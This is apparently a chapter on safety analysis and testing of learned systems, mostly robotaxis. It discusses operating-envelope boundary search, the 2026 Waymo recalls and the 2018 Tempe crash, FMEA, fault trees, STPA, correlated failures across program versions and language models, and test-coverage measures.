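A robotaxi team can still work in the same order. It might begin at noon on dry, quiet streets at 25 mph, write down the detection rate it expects, run the test and compare the result with its prediction. It then changes one condition slightly and repeats the test. The predictions are weaker than in flight testing because no equation gives a neural network's detection rate at dusk, so the team mostly has to extrapolate from earlier scores.

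A learned component can pass tests at two points in its operating range and fail between them. Suppose a pedestrian detector was trained on many images from daylight and night, but few from the half hour at dusk when street lamps and headlights come on while the sky is still bright. It passes at 1,000 lux, roughly an overcast day, and at 10 lux, a lit street at night, but misses people at 100 lux. Although 100 lux lies between the two tested values, the dusk images combine daylight and artificial light in a way that neither set of training images prepared the model for.

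Some conditions have no scale. Testers can't tell whether replacing orange cones with orange barrels is a small or large change for a given model without trying it. Conditions also occur together, and a team that varies them one at a time will miss failures that only a combination causes.

### Searching for the boundary

Evenly spaced tests waste effort where performance hardly changes. In a boundary search, testers start with a few widely spaced points, then put most of the remaining tests between neighbouring points with very different results.

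The invented results below show the percentage of pedestrians that two detectors find in simulated fog.

| Visibility | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 99 | 99 |
| 400 m | 95 | 99 |
| 300 m | 88 | 98 |
| 200 m | 79 | 97 |
| 100 m | 69 | 37 |
| Average | 86 | 86 |

Detector B's detection rate drops sharply between 200 and 100 metres. The testers try 150 metres, where it passes, then 125, where it fails, and keep halving the interval in which the result changes. After five of these tests, including the first two, they know that the edge lies between about 138 and 141 metres. They have used ten test points in all, whereas a grid with the same spacing across the whole range would need 129. Each point still needs many runs, because a single run is not enough to estimate a detection rate well.

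Halving finds one edge and is reliable only if there are no others. If Detector B also failed in a narrow band around 350 metres, as the pedestrian detector did at dusk, halving would miss it. Testers therefore reserve some tests to scatter across the regions that seem safe. When several conditions vary, they can fit a statistical model to the results so far and run the next tests where it predicts a steep change or where its predictions are least certain.

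The two detectors have the same average, so the record has to include how each one's performance declines as visibility falls. Detector A degrades gradually. If the requirement is 95 per cent, the team can set the limit at 400 metres, and performance drops only slightly if the car strays just past it. Detector B meets the requirement in much thicker fog and then fails abruptly, so its limit needs a margin based on how accurately the car can measure visibility. If that measurement can be wrong by 30 metres, a limit of 141 metres would let the car drive in a true visibility of 111 metres, well past the point where the detector fails, so the limit should be at least 171 metres.

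When performance drops abruptly, testers should record where the drop occurs, how large it is and the interval within which they located it. They should also note whether any warning signs came first, such as falling confidence scores, and whether performance recovered when conditions improved. For instance, an agent that loses track of its task in a very long conversation may not recover when the next message is short.

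### Detecting when the system has left its envelope

A limit on visibility is useful only if something can detect when the car has reached it. The National Academies write that a system should ideally have a detector that recognises when it is outside its operating domain, and should then refuse to operate. For a car restricted to freeways in daylight and good weather, the detector might use satellite navigation to check the car's location and a camera to check for darkness, fog and rain. Engineers restrict the operating domain because perception makes mistakes, but enforcing the restriction also depends on perception, since the component that judges the weather from camera images is usually learned as well.

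Suppose fog is present during 100 of every 10,000 hours of driving. A detector that misses 5 per cent of foggy hours and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of clear ones will let the car drive in fog for 5 hours and stop it needlessly during 198 clear hours. About two-thirds of its alarms will therefore be false. Making the detector more sensitive would reduce the missed fog but cause more needless stops. The detector may also miss fog just when the perception system it protects is failing, because the two can share a cause of failure. For example, low sun that washes out the camera image can hide both the fog and a pedestrian.

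Engineers can reduce the circularity by using information from outside the car's own perception. A map can mark roads that flood, a weather service can report storms, and a road authority can list planned closures. These sources also have gaps. A weather service that covers a whole district may have no data on water on the road under one bridge.

Even a perfect envelope detector would not be enough, because in what the National Academies call open worlds, a system will meet new kinds of objects while every stated condition still holds. For example, a new type of delivery vehicle can appear on a dry street at noon. The system has to recognise that the object is unfamiliar, which current methods cannot do reliably. Its developers then have to collect data on the new object, retrain the model and often change how the system responds.

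Until then, the system needs to respond cautiously. The National Academies suggest that if a car's cameras cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer, since it may recognise the object from there. This is sensible when a closer view is enough to identify the object.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

In the spring of 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove into places they should have avoided, and the company recalled its driving software twice. American manufacturers report such defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, which publishes the reports, so the accounts in them are Waymo's own. In both reports, Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the defect, as one would expect when every car runs the same software.

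NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers up to 3,791 vehicles. On April 20 an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio and that nobody was hurt. The actual harm was the loss of one car, but Waymo described the risk as loss of vehicle control, which could have been critical with passengers aboard.

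The car's perception worked, at least in part, but its response was wrong. Slowing down and moving closer helps a car identify an unknown object, but a closer view of brown water reveals little about its depth. The car would have passed a test that scored only whether it detected the flood.

Waymo does not list its "approved scope of operation" in the report, so outsiders cannot compare the flooded road with a written limit. On the day of the incident, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude additional conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads, so its cars had been allowed to drive in those conditions before. The report describes no change to how a car responds once it meets deep water. Because the interim remedy relied on maps and weather information instead of the car's view of the road, it avoids the circular problem for floods that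 somebody can predict, but not for a burst water main on a dry day. Waymo was still developing a final remedy, and on May 11 NHTSA required an amended report describing it, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

The other recall covers up to 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, on April 11 and 19, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones six times because they did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered active construction. Waymo said this happened because the software did not recognise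 the construction zone, gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

Freeways were part of the envelope for these cars, but the report does not state how the approved scope treated construction zones. The difference between the causes matters for testing because more pictures of ramp signs, which might have helped in Phoenix, would not help a car that detects the cones but ranks another hazard above them. To find that fault, a tester has to present both hazards together and check which one the car avoids.

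This time Waymo changed the software as well as the operating rules. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority than other hazards and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be inside one. Slowing down makes an entry less severe when the car doesn't recognize the zone in time to avoid it. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones better and to let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered one. It began resuming freeway driving on June 25.

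Calculating a failure rate from the thirteen incidents would require knowing how many construction zones the cars passed correctly. The report does not include that number, and Waymo's total mileage would not supply it. The seven Bay Area cases also may not be independent, since they happened on one day in cars running the same software.

The problem returned in the autumn. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The department noted that these incidents followed the corrective actions Waymo had taken since May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving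 cars* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended all freeway driving, which affected five of its 13 operating areas. The repair may have been incomplete, or a different mechanism may have caused the same kind of entry, as had already happened between Phoenix and the Bay Area.

A further recall followed on November 19. It covered 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes.

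Waymo filed another recall that day over an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car stopped on May 8 when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and because the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. If the requirement were only that the car stop for an officer, this would have counted as a success, and a test that ended once the car was stationary would have missed the failure. The requirement has to be that the car stays stopped until the officer releases it, even when it cannot see the officer.

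## Analysing how failures combine before testing

A system with 20 known failure modes has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and each can occur under many operating conditions, so no team can test them all. Engineers therefore work out on paper which failures and combinations could cause serious harm, then spend their test time on those.

The three main methods are easiest to compare on one small system, such as a simplified robotaxi. A camera films the road, and a learned detector picks out people and vehicles. A planner chooses the car's path and speed and sends commands to the brake. When the planner cannot interpret a scene, it stops the car and contacts a remote operator, who looks at the video and may tell it to proceed.

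### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's components and the ways each can fail. For each failure mode, they record its effect on the whole system, how anyone would notice it, and a remedy. They usually add a severity score to decide which failures to address first. A short version for the robotaxi might look like this.

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | How anyone would notice | Remedy |
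|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Repeats an old image | The detector reports a scene that has passed | Time stamps stop advancing | Stop when images are out of date |
| Detector | Misses a pedestrian | The car keeps its speed | The output looks normal | Add a radar that can brake the car on its own |
| Detector | Reports a pedestrian who is not there | The car brakes for nothing and a following car may hit it | A radar finds no object | Brake hard only if the radar agrees |
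| Planner | Misjudges where a pedestrian is heading | The car brakes too late | Predicted and actual paths differ | Slow down when the prediction is uncertain |
| Brake | Loses pressure | The car stops late or not at all | Pressure sensor | Add a second brake circuit |
| Remote operator | Answers late | The car blocks a lane | Waiting time | Pull over after a set wait |

For a learned detector, the row "makes a wrong prediction" would be too broad. To split it, *Planning for Mistakes* recommends the guidewords of another classic method, the hazard and operability study. Analysts combine each output with each guideword. For the detector, for example, "no" suggests a missed pedestrian, "more" a crowd where one person is standing, "part of" a box around only the person's legs, and "late" a detection that arrives after the car should have braked. Pan and colleagues add rows for AI agents at all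 four of their levels of failure. One such failure is brittleness, where an agent's results change sharply when a tester rephrases the request. One remedy is to give the agent inputs in a fixed, checked format.

FMEA is good at finding single failures, including silent ones, but the analyst fills in each row as if everything else works. The remedies in the two detector rows are both sensible, but they conflict. If the car brakes hard only when camera and radar agree, it will not brake hard for a pedestrian whom either one misses. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the car would fail to brake hard for about two in 1,000, which is worse than with the camera alone.

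### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, engineers write the accident at the top, ask what could cause it, and repeat the question for each cause. They join causes with an "or" if any one of them is enough and with an "and" if all of them must occur together.

Suppose the robotaxi hits a pedestrian crossing in front of it. This happens if the brake fails or the planner does not command braking in time. The planner may mispredict the pedestrian's path, or receive no report of a pedestrian because the camera failed or the detector missed the person. The robotaxi may also have stopped at a confusing scene and then driven on because the remote operator wrongly told it to.

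From the tree, engineers derive the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the accident. The robotaxi has five:

- the brake fails;
- the camera fails;
- the detector misses the pedestrian;
- the planner misjudges the path;
- the scene is confusing and the operator wrongly tells the car to proceed.

Four of the five sets contain a single event, so one failure is enough. A radar that can brake the car on its own would add "the radar misses the pedestrian" to every set except the first. The brake would still be a single point of failure, which engineers working on the perception system could easily have overlooked.

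Engineers can also remove an event from the tree. In an example from *Planning for Mistakes*, the software that reads a train's door sensor may crash and let the door close on a passenger. If the door stays open whenever the software stops responding, a crash can no longer cause that accident. The book also advises including assumptions about the surroundings, such as adequate lighting or a careful operator, as events in the tree, since these can fail too.

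For a learned component, it recommends treating a wrong prediction as a basic event, without breaking it down into causes, because engineers can seldom say why the model was wrong. This keeps the fault tree manageable, but it groups all misses together, whether they happen at noon or in low sun. A single probability for all of them will be too low for some conditions and too high for others. It is safer to estimate separate probabilities for the conditions in the operating envelope that affect the detector most.

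A fault tree contains only the events the analysts thought of, and they usually think of failures. In April 2026, a Waymo car detected a flood and drove on. That incident is hard to fit into a fault tree, because an engineer looking for a broken part would not have found the cause.

### STPA and unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which no part has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect touchdown but also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew such sensors did this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and switched off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface.

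STPA has four steps. The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system, called hazards, could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of which people or components give commands to which others and what feedback they get. Next they look for unsafe control actions, commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. Finally, they work out how each unsafe control action could happen, for instance through wrong feedback or a missing requirement.

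A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to two commands in the robotaxi.

| | Planner: "brake" | Remote operator: "proceed" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A pedestrian is stepping into the road | The car is blocking an ambulance |
| Given in the wrong context | The road is clear and a lorry is close behind | The road ahead is flooded |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The pedestrian is already too close for the car to stop | Somebody has walked in front of the car since the operator looked |
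| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A second pedestrian is still crossing behind a van | The permission still applies at the next obstacle |

An operator's permission for a car to move can arrive too late. For example, the video takes two seconds to reach her, and she studies it for six and correctly sees that the road is empty. By the time her permission reaches the car, a child has walked in front of it. The video link, the operator and the planner have all worked as intended, but the design lacks a requirement that the planner check the road again before moving the car. The example also gives testers a specific case to run, in which a pedestrian appears between the operator's decision and the car's response.

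Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that FMEA, fault trees and similar methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They are promoting their own method, and the evidence they cite is presentations at workshops devoted to it. The claim that STPA finds more software and design problems is plausible, because the older methods mostly start from failures. But STPA gives no probabilities, and its tables grow quickly. With ten commands, four ways of being unsafe and twenty contexts, people have 800 combinations to consider. STPA can also lead analysts to ask what happens if the detector misses a cyclist, but it doesn't tell them which cyclists the detector misses.

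A team with enough time can use STPA to find missing requirements, FMEA to examine each part, and a fault tree to calculate how often the known combinations should occur. That calculation must also account for how much the events depend on one another.

### What dependence does to the numbers

Suppose the robotaxi now has a radar that can brake the car, and the camera and radar channels each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian one time in a million.

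Suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses come from a shared cause, such as a bent bracket that holds both sensors. Like the dirt in the pumps' supply pipe, the bracket then causes nearly all the joint misses, making both channels miss one pedestrian in 10,000. The channels' other misses coincide by chance for less than one pedestrian in a million (0.0009 × 0.0009). The pair therefore misses about a hundred times as many pedestrians as we would expect from multiplying the two channels' miss rates.

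Engineers therefore gain more by reducing the shared cause of failure than the separate ones. If they make the separate causes ten times rarer but leave the bracket alone, the car will still miss about one pedestrian in 10,000. Reducing the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth, with the separate causes unchanged, lowers the rate to about one in 90,000.

The two channels can also fail together without sharing a defect. Suppose that heavy spray affects one encounter in a hundred, and that each channel misses a tenth of pedestrians in spray and none otherwise. Each channel then misses one pedestrian in 1,000 on average. If the misses within spray are independent, both channels miss one pedestrian in a hundred there, which is again one in 10,000 over all encounters. An engineer who multiplies the two averages gets one in a million, which is too low by a factor of a hundred because the same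 encounters are difficult for both sensors. Calculating the joint rate separately for each condition and then combining the results avoids this error.

Testing may not reveal that program versions don't fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions are independent, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if the true rate were once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would still have a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent.

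### Programs and models that make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in 1984 and reported the results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each version only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests.

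They then ran all 27 versions on one million random test cases and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two versions failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. In two of those cases, eight versions failed.

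Some pairs failed together much more often than the overall figure suggests. In a million tests, one Virginia version failed 323 times and one Irvine version failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have been expected to fail together 0.3 times. The Irvine version failed on all 323 inputs on which the Virginia version failed, so including both in a vote would never have helped.

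Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. To decide whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student checked only for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Because the rest of their programs differed, this caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, all 37 on inputs where the first also failed. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers when the computer rounded the numbers. That mistake caused two versions to fail together only eight times. Counting similar faults in the code is therefore a poor way to predict joint failures, so a tester has to run the versions on the same inputs.

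The programs in the experiment were at most about 1,000 lines long, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other applications. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the work, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Butler and Finelli, experiments by other researchers confirmed the main finding. Using several versions can still be worthwhile, because two versions that fail together ten times as often as independence predicts can still be far more reliable as a pair than either is alone.

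Cost used to discourage people from writing many versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and that people have begun to experiment with generating many from one specification. However, 27 programs written by one model have less varied authors than Knight and Leveson's 27 did.

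The evidence so far suggests that different models also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies. Citing 2026 experiments on agents that share a model, Pan and colleagues warn engineers not to multiply agents' reliabilities without evidence that the agents fail independently.

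Whether failures are independent matters when one agent checks another. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one task out of 20, and a reviewing agent misses one in ten of the mistakes that engineers plant to test it. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected mistake in 200 tasks. But if the reviewer runs on the same model and misses half of the agent's own mistakes, the figure is one in 40. To measure that miss rate, the tester needs mistakes that the first agent actually made. Pan and colleagues add that a reviewing stage with no new information only reprocesses what the first agent had. A reviewer that runs the code gets information that rereading it would not provide.

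### Errors that set off other errors

A failure in one component can also make another component more likely to fail soon after. Pan and colleagues summarise a simulation of this effect in self-driving cars, run by a separate group led by Fenglian Pan (2024). That group injected errors into three perception modules, which located objects in the flat camera image, located them in three-dimensional space, and worked out the car's position. It varied the weather and the timing of the injected errors, and recorded when each module went wrong.

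Its statistical model gives each module an error rate with two parts:

rate of errors in module m = the module's own rate + the extra rate triggered by recent errors in other modules.

Suppose the three-dimensional module makes two errors an hour by itself, and each error in the two-dimensional module causes an average of 0.3 more in the three-dimensional one. If the two-dimensional module makes ten errors an hour, the three-dimensional module will make 2 + 10 × 0.3, or five. An engineer who studied only the three-dimensional module would measure five errors an hour but would not know that the two-dimensional module caused three of them. Halving the two-dimensional module's errors would reduce that rate to 3.5 without any change to the three-dimensional module.

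Models that treated the modules as independent fitted the simulated data less well. Because the researchers introduced the errors themselves, they could check the model against the errors' known sources, which is rarely possible on the road. The simulation does not show how strong these effects are in real cars. Pan and colleagues say that nobody has yet published field records detailed enough to estimate these effects for agents that pass work to one another.

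### Do accidents need several failures?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways operators do not expect, and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in, so small failures can combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. An extra safety device may help, but it also adds interactions, as the conflicting radar rules did in the robotaxi.

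Richard Cook, a doctor who studied safety in hospitals, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems always contain small faults, and that they keep working because they have safeguards and people compensate for the faults. An accident needs several faults at once, each too minor to cause it alone, so Cook thought it was a mistake to look for a single root cause.

The argument is persuasive after an accident but is little help in predicting when or where the next one will happen. If a system has several safeguards, an accident has to get past all of them, so we should expect investigators to find several faults. There is also no agreed scale for how strongly the parts of a system interact. Commercial aircraft became more complex over the same decades that flying became much safer, so complexity alone is a poor guide to the accident rate.

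Faults are also common on days without accidents. Suppose a system has five safeguards and each is out of order on 5 per cent of days, independently of the others. All five are out of order on about one day in three million, but at least one is out of order on 23 per cent of days. Investigators who visit only after accidents will always find faults, but they cannot tell how dangerous each one is without also knowing how often it occurs on ordinary days.

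Perrow and Cook are more useful to testers as a reason to collect those figures than as a way to predict the next accident. A team can log each time a safeguard is missing or triggered, see which safeguards tend to be weak at the same time, and test the worst pairs by injecting two faults at once. But it should not assume that an accident needs several faults, since failing to detect one pedestrian was enough to cause an accident in the robotaxi without a radar.

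### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and street lamps lit it, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

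The car had detected her in time. According to the investigators' report, quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive adds that the system kept changing its classification of her and did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also programmed the car to delay emergency braking by one second to avoid braking hard for false alarms.

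A car at 40 mph covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, which is ample room to stop. In 1.2 seconds it covers only about 21 metres, and it needs about 23 metres to stop, even when braking hard.

Other safeguards were missing or did not work. Volvo had fitted the car with an automatic emergency brake, but this was off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene, but she was watching a video on her phone. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the crew of each test car to one safety driver less than five months earlier. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

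With two safety drivers and Volvo's brake, the cut set in a fault tree would have had up to four events: the software brakes too late, the first driver doesn't react, the second driver doesn't react, and Volvo's brake doesn't prevent the crash. Uber chose to use one driver and not to use Volvo's brake, so only the late braking and the driver's failure to react remained. That failure was also more likely than it might seem, because people find it hard to keep watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene. A test of the driver's reactions on her first morning would have underestimated the probability that she would miss an emergency months later.

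FMEA would have had a row for the wrong classification, but the failure might have looked acceptable with "the safety driver intervenes" listed as the remedy. STPA would have directed attention to the braking command. The planner did not brake for an object moving into the car's path because the system could not reliably identify the object. The car should have been required to slow down for anything solid that might enter its path, regardless of how it was classified. That requirement is easy to see in hindsight, and nobody can know whether an analysis in 2017 would have produced it.

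Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own claim, and it covers only how the software would have handled a single case that its engineers already knew. A car with the revised software, one distracted driver and no other automatic braking would still have had only the software and the driver as safeguards against the next object it could not classify.

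### San Francisco, 2025

On December 20, 2025, one outside event affected many vehicles at once in San Francisco, unlike at Tempe, where several weaknesses combined in a single vehicle. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and put out traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the signals were out and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service.

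In its account of the outage, Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before going. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

This can happen quickly, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each answer takes a worker 30 seconds. The 400 requests an hour keep between three and four workers busy, so a staff of ten seems more than enough. Then a power cut darkens traffic signals across the city, and each car asks for help six times an hour. Ten workers can answer only 1,200 of the 4,800 requests an hour, so the queue grows by 3,600 an hour, even though every car and worker is performing as well as the day before.

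A test with one car at one dark traffic signal would not have found the problem, because the operator would have answered within seconds. The FMEA table for the simplified robotaxi lists "answers late" only as a failure of one operator serving one car. To find the fleet-wide failure, analysts have to ask what could make all the cars need the operator at the same time, and testers have to send the remote staff that many requests at once.

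Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and would revise the rules for asking for confirmation. Fewer requests will shorten the queue in the next outage but will also remove a human check from some crossings, so testing needs to measure how often the car is wrong when it decides to go without asking.

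## Choosing test conditions and measuring coverage

Once a team has listed the dangerous conditions and combinations, it has to choose which to test and decide when it has tested enough. Teams usually measure this by coverage, the share of a defined set of conditions, combinations or internal states that the tests have exercised. A coverage figure means little without a definition of the set, because the same tests can cover every line of a program, a tenth of the weather conditions it will operate in and none of the sequences of events that lead to accidents.

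### Coverage of ordinary code

Suppose a robotaxi's software contains this rule: brake if the object ahead is a pedestrian and is less than 30 metres away, or if the remote operator orders a stop. Statement coverage is the share of the code's statements that the tests run. One test in which the car brakes runs every statement in this rule. Branch coverage requires tests in which each decision is true and tests in which it is false, so this rule also needs a test in which the car does not brake.

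Both can miss a simple mistake. If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the car would brake for a pedestrian 200 metres away. A test with a pedestrian at 10 metres and another with a lorry at 200 metres would reach full branch coverage, and the faulty rule would pass both.

Aviation authorities expect a stricter measure for software whose failure could cause a crash. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. Four tests are enough for the braking rule.

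| Pedestrian | Under 30 metres | Operator orders a stop | Car should brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in whether the object is a pedestrian, and the decision changes. The first and third differ only in distance, and the last two differ only in the operator's order. The third test exposes the typing mistake. For a decision with 20 conditions, MC/DC can need as few as 21 tests, while testing every combination would take about a million.

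These measures are useful because programmers write decisions into the code, and a line that no test has run could contain any mistake. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, point out that a learned model's decision logic is not written as program statements. For every image, the code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies numbers by the model's parameters and adds them up. Testing with one photograph of an empty street therefore runs nearly every line, even if the network is untrained and its parameters are random. Code coverage remains useful for the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that checks whether a camera image is out of date.

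### Neuron coverage

In their 2017 paper on DeepXplore, a tool for testing neural networks, Pei and colleagues proposed replacing code coverage with neuron coverage. A network consists of neurons, small units that each compute one number from their inputs. A neuron is activated when its output exceeds a chosen threshold, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. The idea is that a neuron no test has activated could cause errors the tests miss, as could a line of code no test has run. Software can calculate neuron coverage without being given the correct outputs, and can alter inputs to activate the remaining neurons.

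Neuron coverage is only loosely analogous to code coverage. A line of code usually has one job, but a network's output depends on many neurons acting together, so tests can activate every neuron at some point and still exercise very few combinations. The measured coverage also depends on the threshold at which a neuron counts as active. Photographs of adults in daylight might activate every neuron in a pedestrian detector without revealing that it cannot recognise a wheelchair user.

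Researchers have since proposed many refinements. Some divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count how many sections the tests reach. Others follow activity from layer to layer. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a criterion called DeepCon that multiplies a neuron's output by the weight of its connection to the next layer, and counts the connections where the product passes a threshold. Surprise adequacy instead measures how much each test input differs from the training data. By this measure, a good test set contains both familiar and surprising inputs, but none so unusual that the system would never receive them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that calculating surprise adequacy takes a lot of computation for large training sets.

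They also report that later experiments found little or no correlation between a test set's neuron coverage and how thoroughly it tested the model. Generating tests to raise coverage did not improve the test set and sometimes produced unrealistic inputs.

Most of that work used image models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied seven coverage criteria to five language models built on the transformer, the design behind current chatbots. They compared inputs that caused errors with inputs that only contained noise, and found that the erroneous ones added only 0.32 per cent more coverage. Most of the coverage gained from an erroneous input therefore came from the input being new to the test set. Using coverage to guide test generation produced more errors, but the increase was small for the computing required. The paper gives it as both 3.35 and 4.56 per cent.

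The criteria did better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 configurations they tracked how diverse the inputs were, and in 30 they tracked how evenly the inputs represented different categories. A low figure may therefore indicate that the inputs are too alike, but a high one is poor evidence that the tests will find errors.

Some newer criteria also lack properties that testers expect. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) criticises a leading criterion, NeuraL Coverage, because its score can depend on the order of the tests and can fall when a test is added. The criterion uses the variance of neurons' outputs. For example, if a neuron outputs 0 on one test and 10 on another, the variance is 25. A third test with an output of 5 lowers it to about 17, although the tests now exercise the neuron at three levels instead of two.

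Neither study shows whether coverage predicts failures in use. The errors in Ren and colleagues' experiment were adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail, and these may differ greatly from the mistakes customers run into. To test the link directly, researchers would record the coverage of many systems' test sets before release and compare it with the systems' failure rates in service. They would also have to control for the number of tests, since larger test sets tend to have higher coverage. Until someone does this, a team can't infer how reliable a system is from 90 per cent neuron coverage.

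### Covering combinations of conditions

A team can instead measure coverage over the conditions in its operating envelope. The National Academies write that mathematical proofs about programs do not scale to large neural networks, so these networks have to be verified by testing, including tests that cover the operating domain. In the simplest version, the team lists the factors that might matter, chooses a few values for each, and checks that every value appears in at least one test. This check can miss failures that occur only when two or more values are combined.

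A covering array is a set of tests that contains every combination of a chosen size at least once. With three factors of two values each, there are eight possible tests, but four are enough to include every pair of values.

| Light | Weather | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | Street |
| Day | Rain | Freeway |
| Night | Dry | Freeway |
| Night | Rain | Street |

The array pairs both day and night with each kind of weather and each kind of road, and it pairs both rain and dry weather with each kind of road. It leaves out half of the triples, including a freeway on a rainy night.

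The saving in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. Suppose a robotaxi team lists ten factors, such as light, rain, road type and the pedestrian's clothing, and gives each four values. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible tests. But ten factors form only 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 pairs of values to cover. They form 120 groups of three, each with 64 combinations, so there are 7,680 triples.

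Each test contains 45 pairs, so 16 tests would cover all 720 if no pair appeared twice, but some repetition is unavoidable. Colbourn (2010) gives the smallest array then known and a lower bound on array size.

| Size of combination | Combinations to cover | Proven minimum number of tests | Smallest array known in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 720 | 19 | 24 |
| Triples | 7,680 | 76 | 112 |
| Groups of four | 53,760 | 304 | 508 |

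The gap between the last two columns is normal. According to NIST, the smallest possible size is generally unknown except in a special case. Someone may also have found smaller arrays since. Colbourn kept a longer list of the best known sizes for many years. It was discontinued in 2025 after he retired, but archived copies remain, according to *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026).

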